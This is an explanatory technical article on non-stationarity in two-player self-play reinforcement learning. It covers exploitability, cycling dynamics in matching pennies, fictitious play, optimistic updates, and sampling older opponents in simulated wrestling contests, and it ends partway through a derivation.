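# Non-stationarity in two-player self-play reinforcement learning

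## What a learner faces when its opponent is learning too

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, which may be zero or negative. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

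In self-play, an agent's opponents are its current self, its past selves or other agents that train alongside it, so nobody has to supply a human expert or a hand-written adversary. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) traces the method back to TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that learned by playing its own current network. The difficulty is that each player is part of the other's environment, so the environment keeps changing as both learn. This is called non-stationarity, meaning change over time in the rewards and transitions a learner faces. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) treats it as what distinguishes multi-agent learning from single-agent learning, and notes that it is also called the moving target problem.

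### The game and its solution

The standard model is the two-player zero-sum Markov game. In state $s$, the learner chooses an action $a$ and the opponent chooses an action $b$. The learner receives a reward $r(s,a,b)$, the opponent loses the same amount (hence "zero-sum"), and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a,b)$. Turn-based games fit this model if the waiting player's only action is to do nothing. The learner's policy is $\pi$, the opponent's is $\mu$, and $J(\pi,\mu)$ is the learner's expected total reward when the two play each other.

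A best response to $\mu$ is a policy that scores highest against it. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Rock, paper, scissors has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each action a third of the time. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy's expected score against any opponent is at least a fixed number called the value of the game, which is zero if the game is symmetric. However, an equilibrium policy does not necessarily exploit a weak opponent. In rock, paper, scissors, it scores zero on average even against someone who always plays rock.

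Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies falls short of equilibrium. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines it as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\mu)-\min_{\mu'} J(\pi,\mu')\Big].$$

Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent wins, averaged over both seats, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. If both players choose rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, the exploitability is 0.4, because a player who switches to paper earns 0.4 a round against either of them. A computer can find the best response exactly in a small game, but in a large one the search requires a separate training run, which may miss the worst weakness. The score between two identical copies can't replace this measure, because it is even however badly the copies play.

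### The one-player problem inside the game

Suppose for a moment that the opponent's policy $\mu$ stays fixed. The learner can then average the opponent out of the game:

$$P_\mu(s'|s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b|s)\,P(s'|s,a,b), \qquad r_\mu(s,a)=\sum_b \mu(b|s)\,r(s,a,b).$$

These two expressions no longer refer to a second player, so they define an ordinary one-player problem, called a Markov decision process. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves that any policy the learner uses produces the same sequences of states and actions, with the same probabilities and the same expected total reward, in this problem as in the original game. The proof requires that the opponent keeps the same policy throughout a game and acts only on a state that both players can see. In poker, the opponent acts on hidden cards, so the learner needs a richer state built from the history of play before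 a similar reduction can work.

When the opponent is also learning, its policy becomes $\mu_t$, where $t$ counts training steps, and both averages take the same subscript. The rules of the game stay the same, but the learner's problem changes at every step. One round of rock, paper, scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, shows the size of the effect. The opponent favors rock at first and later moves to scissors, a sensible response to a learner that has discovered paper.

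| Learner's action | Expected reward against (0.6 rock, 0.2 paper, 0.2 scissors) | Expected reward against (0.2 rock, 0.2 paper, 0.6 scissors) |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 |
| Paper | 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |
| Scissors | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |

Paper has gone from the best action to the worst. A learner that kept playing it would see its expected payoff fall from +0.4 to −0.4. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy stays the same.

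Malenfant also limits how fast this can happen. If $D$ is the total variation distance between the opponent's old and new policies, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in its action probabilities, then no expected reward can shift by more than $2R_{\max}D$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute size. In the example, $D$ is ½(0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4 and $R_{\max}$ is 1, so the limit is 0.8, which is exactly how much the expected reward for paper falls. Small changes in the opponent's policy therefore change the learner's problem only slightly, though over a long run they can add up to a complete reversal.

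### What stops working

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that single-agent convergence guarantees no longer hold when the opponent is also learning. Q-learning, for example, estimates the long-run reward of every action in every state and adjusts the estimate after each experience. If the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate and every action is tried in every state infinitely often, the estimates provably converge to the true values. But the proof assumes that $P$ and $r$ are fixed, and with a learning opponent there is no single set of true values to converge to.

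Shrinking step sizes can even do harm. Suppose a learner scores all three actions after each round of rock, paper, scissors and ranks them by their average score over all of training. It plays 1,000 rounds against the opponent that favors rock, which then switches to favoring scissors. Paper keeps the highest average for another 500 rounds, losing an expected 0.4 per round. A constant step size would react sooner, but its estimates would never settle.

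Stored experience becomes outdated for the same reason. Many algorithms store past moves and their results in a replay buffer and learn from each of them several times. This is sound only while the past represents the future, which *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links to a stationary environment. In a buffer filled against the rock-lover, paper wins 60% of the time, but against the new opponent it wins 20%. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) offers two fixes. One marks each record with its age so that the network can tell old conditions from new. The other weights each record by how likely the other player's move is now, divided by how likely it was when recorded. Rounds in which the opponent played rock would count for a third (0.2/0.6), rounds with scissors would count three times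 (0.6/0.2), and the reweighted average for paper would be 0.6 × ⅓ − 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, which is correct for the new opponent. Both fixes worked in a test on StarCraft combat, where the other agents were teammates. Reweighting requires the other player's old and new move probabilities, which the trainer has in self-play.

Most modern methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the final result from any given state, and its predictions depend on how the opponent played during training. If a position used to win because the opponent overlooked a defence, the critic keeps rating it highly for a while after the opponent finds that defence. Many algorithms compute the value of one state from the estimated value of the next, so the error also spreads to earlier positions.

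Surveys classify the responses to a changing opponent in different ways. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues rank algorithms by sophistication: some ignore the change, some forget old data, some prepare for a known class of opponents, some learn a model of the opponent, and some reason about an opponent that is reasoning about them. Papoudakis and colleagues, who cover deep networks, add critics that receive every player's actions during training and networks prepared in advance to adapt quickly. They also list self-play itself as a remedy, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also presents it as a way to make learning more stable. Self-play can help even though the opponent keeps changing, because the trainer controls both players. An ordinary learner can only react to its opponent, whereas someone running self-play can slow the opponent's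 learning, freeze it, bring back an older copy, or hold both players near a common reference.

### PPO, entropy and KL divergence

The learning rule in many of these systems is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The agent plays a batch of games with its current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. For each action it took, it estimates the advantage $A$, the amount by which things went better than the critic had predicted, and then makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less so. PPO's contribution is a brake. With $\rho=\pi(a|s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

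$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With the common setting $\epsilon=0.2$, PPO's clipped objective gives no further gain for raising the probability of an action that did well once that probability has risen by a fifth. The agent then discards the batch and plays new games, so stale records are a minor problem for PPO, but a stale critic is a larger one. Clipping restrains each player's own policy updates, so in self-play it also roughly limits how fast the other player's opponent changes.

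Another version of PPO replaces the clipping by a penalty on the KL divergence between the old policy and the new. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $q$ assigns less probability to actions that are common under $p$. For the example opponent's policies before and after the change, it is 0.4 × ln 3, or about 0.44.

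Implementations usually add an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness in the policy. The entropy of a policy over $n$ actions equals $\log n$ minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy, so the bonus pulls the policy towards choosing all actions equally often. In one-player problems, this mainly keeps the learner exploring. Against an opponent, it also makes the learner less predictable and so harder to exploit. Murphy reports that one-player implementations usually weight the bonus between 0 and 0.01, while two-player zero-sum games tend to need 0.05 to 2.0. Pulling a policy towards the uniform policy or some other reference is called regularisation, and it appears again in the work on Stratego.

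### Who updates when

Self-play schedules differ in how they spread non-stationarity over time. In simultaneous training, both players update after every batch, so each faces an opponent whose policy keeps changing, but only slightly at each update.

In alternating training, one player is frozen while the other adapts, and then they swap roles. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual practice. Each stage is a one-player problem and keeps the guarantees of one, but the problem can change abruptly when the players swap. If two rock-paper-scissors players each train to a full best response, they jump from one pure action to the next, and the reward for a given action can change from +1 to −1. Long stages also make each player more likely to fit the quirks of a single frozen opponent. For this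 reason, *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) modifies a scheme in which the newly trained agent replaces the opponent after convergence, so that opponents change earlier.

The remaining schedule uses one network for both players. Murphy illustrates it with chess, where the position is represented as a pair, with the pieces of the player to move first and the opponent's second, and the pair is swapped when the turn changes. Each game then provides experience from both points of view, and every improvement in the learner also improves its opponent. This suits symmetric games, but a pursuer and an evader have different jobs and generally need separate policies.

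### A matched opponent, and how training goes wrong

Researchers claim that a moving opponent helps because it stays about as strong as the learner, who would learn little from an opponent that was much stronger or weaker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes self-play as a natural curriculum in which the difficulty rises automatically. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) provides some direct evidence from a card game usually played by four. PPO agents that trained against their current selves did better on all three reported comparisons than agents that trained against earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), but only by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points. The training budget was small, and the paper acknowledges that older opponents might help in longer runs.

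One player can become much stronger than the other. Learning then stalls because the weaker player loses whatever it does, so no action is better than another and all its advantages are close to zero. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) set a wind-farm controller against an adversary that falsifies sensor readings, and self-play ended with the adversary dominating. Two other training schemes in the same work produced weaker adversaries, which could no longer carry out attacks they had mastered earlier.

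That loss is forgetting, in which an agent can no longer beat opponents that it used to beat. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, measured it in simulated drones, where a pursuer tries to keep an evader in its field of view and both update simultaneously. The pursuer saved at update 10,000 kept the evader saved at the same update in view 72.8% of the time. The final pursuer managed only 53.6% against that same evader, and in a second run the figure fell from 71.2% to 42.7%. The final pursuers scored 90.9% and 79.3% against their current partners, though. Part of the drop reflects lost specialisation, because the earlier pursuer had been training against the evader used in the test. But the evaders declined too, and they ended training slightly worse against a fixed scripted pursuer than they had started. Simultaneous training still had the best average results of the three schemes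 compared under equal training budgets, over two runs each.

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026), a small study in which two separate PPO agents compete to colour a grid, reports a sharper collapse. After 8,000 games, one agent beat a player that moves at random 73.5% of the time. After 12,000 games, it won only 21.6% of the time, but its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% and so did not reveal the decline. The two agents had adapted to each other and were both highly exploitable. Singh describes this end state as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow policies, but judged by wins it cannot be one, because an equilibrium policy in a symmetric zero-sum game does not lose on average to any opponent. The evidence is a single run with an entropy weight of 0.01, well below the range that Murphy gives for such games, and Singh's ablations did not vary that weight.

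Cycling, in which policies keep replacing one another without approaching an equilibrium, is the problem most particular to games. It can arise wherever strategy A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues call non-transitive. In such games, beating the previous version does not prove that the learner has improved. If the opponent in the example switches to scissors, the learner moves to rock, the opponent to paper, and the learner to scissors, until both are back where they began and as exploitable as before. Some forgetting is then unavoidable, because no single policy is a best response to every stage of the cycle. Murphy states that self-play provably reaches an equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, where both players see everything relevant, but that it may oscillate under imperfect information, which includes hidden cards and simultaneous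 moves. Taking smaller steps does not by itself prevent this, even in a game with only two actions.

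## Matching pennies: why two learners circle instead of settling

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. The first player wins a point if the sides match, and the second wins a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. The game is small enough that we can work out by hand what happens when both players learn by gradient steps, each shifting its policy in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest.

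### The circle

Let $p$ and $q$ be the players' probabilities of showing heads, and let $u=2p-1$ and $v=2q-1$ be their leanings towards heads. A leaning runs from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and the equilibrium is (0,0). The first player's expected payoff is the chance of a match minus the chance of a mismatch, which equals $uv$, and the second player's is $-uv$. A best response has an expected payoff of $|v|$ against the second player and $|u|$ against the first, so the exploitability of the pair is $\tfrac12(|u|+|v|)$.

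The gradient of $uv$ with respect to $p$ is $2v$. If $p$ changes at that rate, $u$ changes twice as fast, and the same reasoning applies to the second player with the sign reversed:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=4v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-4u.$$

Suppose the first player leans towards heads and the second is even. The second player drifts towards tails to avoid matches. The first player then does better with tails and follows, and once it leans towards tails, the second player turns back towards heads. The chase never ends, because

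$$\frac{d}{dt}(u^2+v^2)=2u(4v)+2v(-4u)=0.$$

The pair therefore stays at a constant distance $r$ from the equilibrium and completes a circle every $\pi/2$ units of time. Each player always moves in the best direction against its current opponent, yet the exploitability keeps oscillating between $0.5r$ and about $0.71r$. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) extends this analysis to all games with two players and two actions. It shows that, apart from the limits on probabilities, the motion has two general forms, elliptical and divergent. It also notes that if gradient learners converge, they must converge to an equilibrium.

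### Finite steps spiral outwards

A computer has to take steps of some finite size $h$. If both players update simultaneously, then

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+4hv_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t-4hu_t.$$

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$u_{t+1}^2+v_{t+1}^2=(1+16h^2)(u_t^2+v_t^2).$$

Each step follows the tangent of the circle, so it lands slightly outside it. With $h=0.05$, the squared distance from the center grows by 4% per step, and the distance goes from 0.1 to 1 in 118 steps, a little under four turns. A pair that starts at (0.1, 0) ends near (−0.27, 0.98), and its exploitability rises from 0.05 to 0.62.

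Halving the step size reduces the growth to 1% per step, so the same total growth takes 463 steps. Part of that delay is just slower learning, because the number of steps multiplied by the step size only about doubles. Shrinking the step size during training does not solve the problem either. If it shrinks fast enough, the distance eventually levels off, but it can never fall, because every factor $1+16h^2$ is greater than 1.

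Eventually the spiral reaches the edge of the square, where a probability hits 0 or 1. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, study a gradient learner that adds up all its past gradients and plays the valid policy closest to the total. For two-action games whose only equilibrium mixes both actions, they prove that after some finite number of steps, at least one player always plays a single action with certainty, unless the pair starts exactly at the equilibrium.

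### Taking turns

Suppose the players take turns instead, so that the second player responds to the first player's new policy:

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+4hv_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t-4hu_{t+1}.$$

Here the players alternate single small steps instead of training at length against a frozen opponent. The quantity $u^2+v^2+4huv$ now stays constant. For $h$ below ½, this describes an ellipse, so the pair keeps circling the equilibrium without drifting outward or converging. From (0.1, 0) with $h=0.05$, its distance from the equilibrium stays between about 0.095 and 0.105 throughout training. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves the general version for zero-sum games in which strategies can be any vectors, provided that the step sizes are not too large for the payoffs. Alternation also saves memory, since the trainer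 need not keep the previous version of either network.

### How general the cycling is

Multiplicative weights is another standard learning rule. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of every action by $e^{\epsilon\times\text{payoff}}$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A short calculation shows that in matching pennies, play still approaches the edge, even though this rule keeps every probability above zero.

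Let $a=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $b=\tfrac12\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. One round changes $a$ by $+\epsilon v$ and $b$ by $-\epsilon u$. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current pair is $\ln\cosh a+\ln\cosh b$. Its slopes in $a$ and $b$ are $u$ and $v$, so to first order it changes by $u(\epsilon v)+v(-\epsilon u)=0$. But $\ln\cosh$ curves upwards and so lies above its tangents, which makes the true change positive whenever the pair is away from the equilibrium.

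*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that the same happens in every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, one that gives every action a positive probability. The players move away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* independently proves the boundary result for constant step sizes. Bailey and Piliouras also cover shrinking step sizes, players with different step sizes, and a wider family of rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Under these rules, a player chooses the policy that maximises its total past payoff minus a penalty, which usually favours mixed policies. The penalty stays the same size while the payoff totals can keep growing, so it does not keep the players near the equilibrium.

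In continuous time, the outward drift disappears for this whole family. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that if the game has an interior equilibrium, almost every starting point is recurrent, meaning that the players return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. The proof tracks the differences between the actions' total payoffs. A cloud of starting points in this space keeps its volume during learning, so it cannot collapse to a single point. A conserved quantity, which plays the role of $u^2+v^2$, stops the cloud from escaping to infinity. Recurrence then follows from Poincaré's recurrence theorem. The result holds even if the two players use different penalties.

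With finite steps, this cloud expands instead. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) prove that under multiplicative weights with a constant step size $\epsilon$, the cloud's volume grows exponentially, which makes learning chaotic. The distance between two runs with almost identical payoff totals doubles within a time of order $1/\epsilon^2$. Cheung and Piliouras conclude that nobody can usefully predict the players' day-to-day behaviour. However, the chaos is in the payoff totals, and even a large change in those totals may hardly affect the probabilities of a policy that already plays one action almost all the time.

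### Why the average can settle

The average policy can converge even while the players keep circling. Since $du/dt=4v$, integrating over a period $T$ gives

$$\frac1T\int_0^T v\,dt=\frac{u(T)-u(0)}{4T}.$$

The numerator is at most 2 in absolute value, so the second player's average leaning is at most $1/(2T)$, and the same holds for the first player. The discrete updates have the same property while they stay inside the square. In the outward spiral from (0.1, 0), the policies averaged over the 118 steps have an exploitability of about 0.03, compared with 0.62 for the last pair.

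The general explanation uses regret, the amount by which the best fixed policy in hindsight would have outscored what a player actually earned. In a zero-sum game, the two players' earnings cancel when their regrets are added together. What remains is the sum of what each player's best fixed policy would have earned against the opponent's average policy, and that is $2T$ times the exploitability of the average pair. Hence

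$$\text{exploitability of the average pair}=\frac{R_1+R_2}{2T},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the regrets after $T$ rounds. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, describe this link between regret and equilibrium as a folklore result. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average approaches equilibrium, whatever the last iterate (the policy at the end of training) is doing.

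Bailey and Piliouras (2019) show that this happens even with fixed steps that carry the players to the boundary. Each cycle takes longer than the one before, and regret grows only as $\sqrt T$, so the average's exploitability falls as $1/\sqrt T$. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves a faster rate of $1/T$ for alternating gradient steps of a small constant size in games with an interior equilibrium. Its numerical worst-case analysis suggests that simultaneous steps cannot beat $1/\sqrt T$.

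The average policy is awkward to use with large neural networks because averaging several networks' weights does not generally produce the average of their policies. Liu and colleagues describe two alternatives. One is to store many snapshots and draw one at random for play, which takes a lot of computing resources in large games. The other is to train a second network to approximate the average, which adds its own error. Neural fictitious self-play, a method used in poker, takes the second approach.

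### Fictitious play

Fictitious play builds the average into the learning rule. George Brown proposed it in 1951, and Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that it converges in zero-sum games. In every round, each player plays a best response to the mixture of actions that the opponent has used so far. (According to Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, Brown's own version updated the players' beliefs in a different order from the one now in textbooks.)

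The table shows the modern version in matching pennies, with ties broken in favour of heads. In round 4, for example, the first player switches to tails to match the second player, who has shown tails in two of the three previous rounds.

| Round | First player | Second player | First player's share of heads so far | Second player's share of heads so far | Exploitability of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
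| 1 | Heads | Heads | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | 2/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Tails | Tails | 3/5 | 1/5 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Tails | Tails | 3/6 | 1/6 | 0.33 |
| 7 | Tails | Heads | 3/7 | 2/7 | 0.29 |
| 8 | Tails | Heads | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0.25 |
| 9 | Tails | Heads | 3/9 | 4/9 | 0.22 |
| 10 | Tails | Heads | 3/10 | 5/10 | 0.20 |

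The players' current policies are as exploitable as possible in every round, since each policy picks one action with certainty. The players also switch actions less and less often, because a longer history takes longer to outweigh. The first player shows heads 3 times, then tails 7 times, then heads 11 times. The players' average policies improve overall, but not steadily. Their exploitability falls to 0.14 after round 14 and is back at 0.20 one round later.

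Robinson's argument guarantees only that fictitious play converges at a rate of $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ in a game where the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, which is $t^{-1/18}$ if both have ten. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every game. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) refuted this for the case where an adversary breaks ties, using a simple game in which one player wins a point from the other only if both pick the same one of $n$ actions. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) showed that this game does reach Karlin's rate with a fixed tie-breaking rule. Matching pennies is the two-action version with the payoffs rescaled, so Karlin's rate holds there too.

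This left open whether slow convergence depends on ties. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) showed that it doesn't, using a ten-action game that has no ties after the first round and in which fictitious play converges at only $t^{-1/3}$. The game links three copies of rock, paper, scissors. Fictitious play spends a long time in one copy before moving to the next, and progress in one copy partly cancels progress in the others. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then constructed a game for every whole number $k\ge2$, with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player, in which the rate is $t^{-1/k}$. At $t^{-1/2}$, reducing exploitability tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds. In the 76-action game, where $k=8$, it takes about 100 million times as many.

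Much of this slowness comes from moving in discrete rounds. As *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts, the continuous-time version converges at rate $1/T$. Robinson's theorem guarantees only that the averages approach the set of equilibria. If a game has several, the averages may keep moving among them, and *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives examples in which no tie-breaking rule prevents this.

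### Optimistic updates

Some methods make the latest policy itself converge. A constant pull towards a reference policy damps the circling, which is the approach taken in Stratego. Optimistic updates instead try to anticipate the opponent's next move. If the last two gradients were $g_{t-1}$ and $g_t$, the learner assumes that the change will continue and steps along $g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1})=2g_t-g_{t-1}$. In matching pennies, this gives

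$$u_{t+1}=u_t+4h(2v_t-v_{t-1}),\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t-4h(2u_t-u_{t-1}).$$

The correction turns each step slightly inwards. After the first few steps, and for $h$ below ⅛, each step multiplies the squared distance by $\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{1-64h^2}\big)$, or roughly $1-16h^2$. With optimism, the players move inwards about as fast as they move outwards under ordinary simultaneous updates. The table compares the three rules, all starting from (0.1, 0) with step size 0.05.

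| Update rule | Distance from equilibrium after 118 steps | Exploitability of the last pair |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Alternating | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Optimistic | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights also converges in the last iterate, assuming a unique equilibrium and a small step size. They did not establish how long convergence takes. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) found in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that it can take arbitrarily long, even with two actions per player.

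In their example, the first player loses ½+δ or ½ with its first action and 0 or 1 with its second, depending on the opponent's choice, where δ is a small positive number. The second player gains whatever the first loses. At equilibrium, the first player chooses its first action with probability 1/(1+δ), which is 99% if δ is 0.01, and the second player mixes almost evenly.

Starting from even policies, the second player moves towards its second action, and the first player responds by playing its first action almost all the time. The second player should then return to an even mix, but it gains only about δ per round by doing so, so the return takes on the order of 1/δ rounds. Meanwhile, the first player accumulates a growing lead for its first action. When the second player passes the equilibrium, the first player should switch to its second action, but it needs on the order of another 1/δ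 rounds to work off that lead, and the second player overshoots in the meantime. Exploitability is therefore still above a fixed constant after on the order of 1/δ rounds, however small δ is. A learner that ranks its actions by their average over all of training, as in the earlier rock, paper, scissors example, reacts slowly for the same reason.

Optimistic gradient learning avoids the trap because it moves the policy back into the valid range after every step. Once the first player chooses its first action with certainty, that action cannot build up any further lead, so the player can switch away from it quickly. The exploitability of the last iterate falls as $1/\sqrt T$, with constants that depend only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. Cai and colleagues also compare optimistic gradient learning with a rule that uses the same squared-distance penalty but adds up the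 whole history. That rule is slow too, which suggests that the long memory is the cause. The word "requires" in their title goes further than their theorem, though, which covers a family of optimistic rules with fixed step sizes. They leave a general condition for future work.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, determined how the delay depends on the game. For games with a single, interior equilibrium, the time needed can grow exponentially in 1/δ, where δ is now the smallest probability in the equilibrium, so the difficult games are those whose equilibrium rarely uses some action. They prove that this dependence on δ cannot be improved. They also show that in two-action games, the best pair of policies visited during training improves at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt T$, even if the last pair is poor. A trainer could save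 the best pair, but finding it means measuring the exploitability of every checkpoint, which takes a lot of computation in a large game.

### Games that do settle

Cycling requires that the best direction for one player depends on what the other is doing. Suppose that the second player also pays the first a bonus of $cu$, which rewards heads and penalises tails. The equations become

$$\frac{du}{dt}=4(v+c),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-4u.$$

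If $c$ is between 0 and 1, the equilibrium moves to (0, −$c$) and the players circle around that point, as long as the circle fits inside the square. If $c$ is greater than 1, $v+c$ is always positive, so heads is better for the first player whatever the second does. The first player moves to pure heads, the second responds with pure tails, and both stay there.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a general version of this result for continuous-time regularised learning. The players gradually stop using actions that are not part of any equilibrium, then keep moving among the remaining ones. They are guaranteed to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, meaning that each player always uses one action. If rock, paper, scissors had a fourth action that always lost to the other three, the players would learn to avoid it but would keep cycling among those three.

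Games of pure skill are the opposite extreme. In these games, each policy has a strength $s$ and the payoff is $J(\pi,\mu)=s(\pi)-s(\mu)$, so the learner's gradient depends only on its own policy, however much the opponent changes. A policy that beats its predecessor also does better than its predecessor against every other opponent. Self-play is then ordinary one-player optimisation, so it makes sense to keep the latest policy.

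## Simulated wrestlers: training against older versions of the opponent

Most physical contests lie somewhere between matching pennies and a game of pure skill. A wrestler has to stay upright whoever it faces, but whether it should charge or sidestep depends on the opponent. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies in four such contests. To handle the opponent's changing behavior, they trained each agent against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, as many later systems do.

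They used two bodies, a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a humanoid with 17.

| Contest | Aim | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Run to goal | Reach the line behind the opponent first | +1000 for the winner, −1000 for the loser, −1000 each if neither arrives |
| You shall not pass | One player runs for the line and the other blocks | Runner: +1000 or −1000. Blocker: −1000 if the runner gets through, otherwise +1000 if still standing and 0 if not |
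| Sumo | Knock the opponent over or push it out of the ring | +1000 for the winner, −1000 for the loser, −1000 each for a draw |
| Kick and defend | One player shoots at a goal and the other defends it | +1000 for the successful side, −1000 for the other, with bonuses for a successful defender that touches the ball or stays standing |

These games are not exactly zero-sum, because a draw in sumo, for example, penalises both players. Each player had its own PPO learner with a separate optimiser. Random limb movements almost never win a contest, so early in training the agents also received a reward for basic skills such as standing and moving forward. This extra reward faded to zero over the first 10–15% of training, after which the agents were rewarded only for the result of the contest.

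### One ant pulls ahead

Bansal and colleagues first trained each player against the newest version of the other. In the run-to-goal game, one ant became much better early in training and the other never recovered. The two ants had the same body and task, so the gap probably began with chance differences. Once the gap was large, the weaker ant lost almost every game and its learning stalled.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *CompetEvo* that the stronger side can suffer too, because a strategy that has only had to beat a helpless opponent lacks robustness. They ran the same two contests, run to goal and sumo, with simulated animals whose leg dimensions changed during training along with their tactics, so a player's opponent could change in body as well as behaviour. Like Bansal and colleagues, they trained each player against older versions of its opponent.

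The remedy is to load an old copy of the opponent for each game. The weaker ant then sometimes plays a copy saved before its opponent became stronger, and can win some of those games. Bansal and colleagues report that this made training more stable and the policies more robust.

### The sampling rule

The trainer saves every version of the opponent and draws one uniformly from versions $\delta v$ to $v$, where $v$ is the newest version and $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. At version 1,000, $\delta=1$ gives the newest version only, $\delta=0.8$ gives versions 800 to 1,000, and $\delta=0$ gives the whole history. For any $\delta$ below 1, the window widens as training continues. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) treats which policies to store and how to draw from them as separate parts of a self-play scheme, and here $\delta$ affects only how the trainer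 draws.

A wide window slows the change the learner faces. Against $v$ equally likely versions, a fixed policy's expected reward is the average of its expected rewards against each version, which lie between −1000 and 1000. Adding one more version can move that average by at most $2000/(v+1)$, or about 2 points when $v$ is 1,000. If the learner faces only the newest version, how far its expected reward can move depends on how much the opponent's last update changed its play.

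Slower change does not guarantee convergence, however. Zhang and colleagues equate $\delta=0$ with fictitious self-play, since the learner faces the same mixture of past strategies as in fictitious play. But Robinson's theorem is about the players' average policies, and a trainer who samples old opponents usually keeps the latest policy. Matching pennies shows the difference. Suppose each player follows the gradient against the average of its opponent's leanings so far, written $\bar u$ and $\bar v$:

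$$\frac{du}{dt}=4\bar v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-4\bar u.$$

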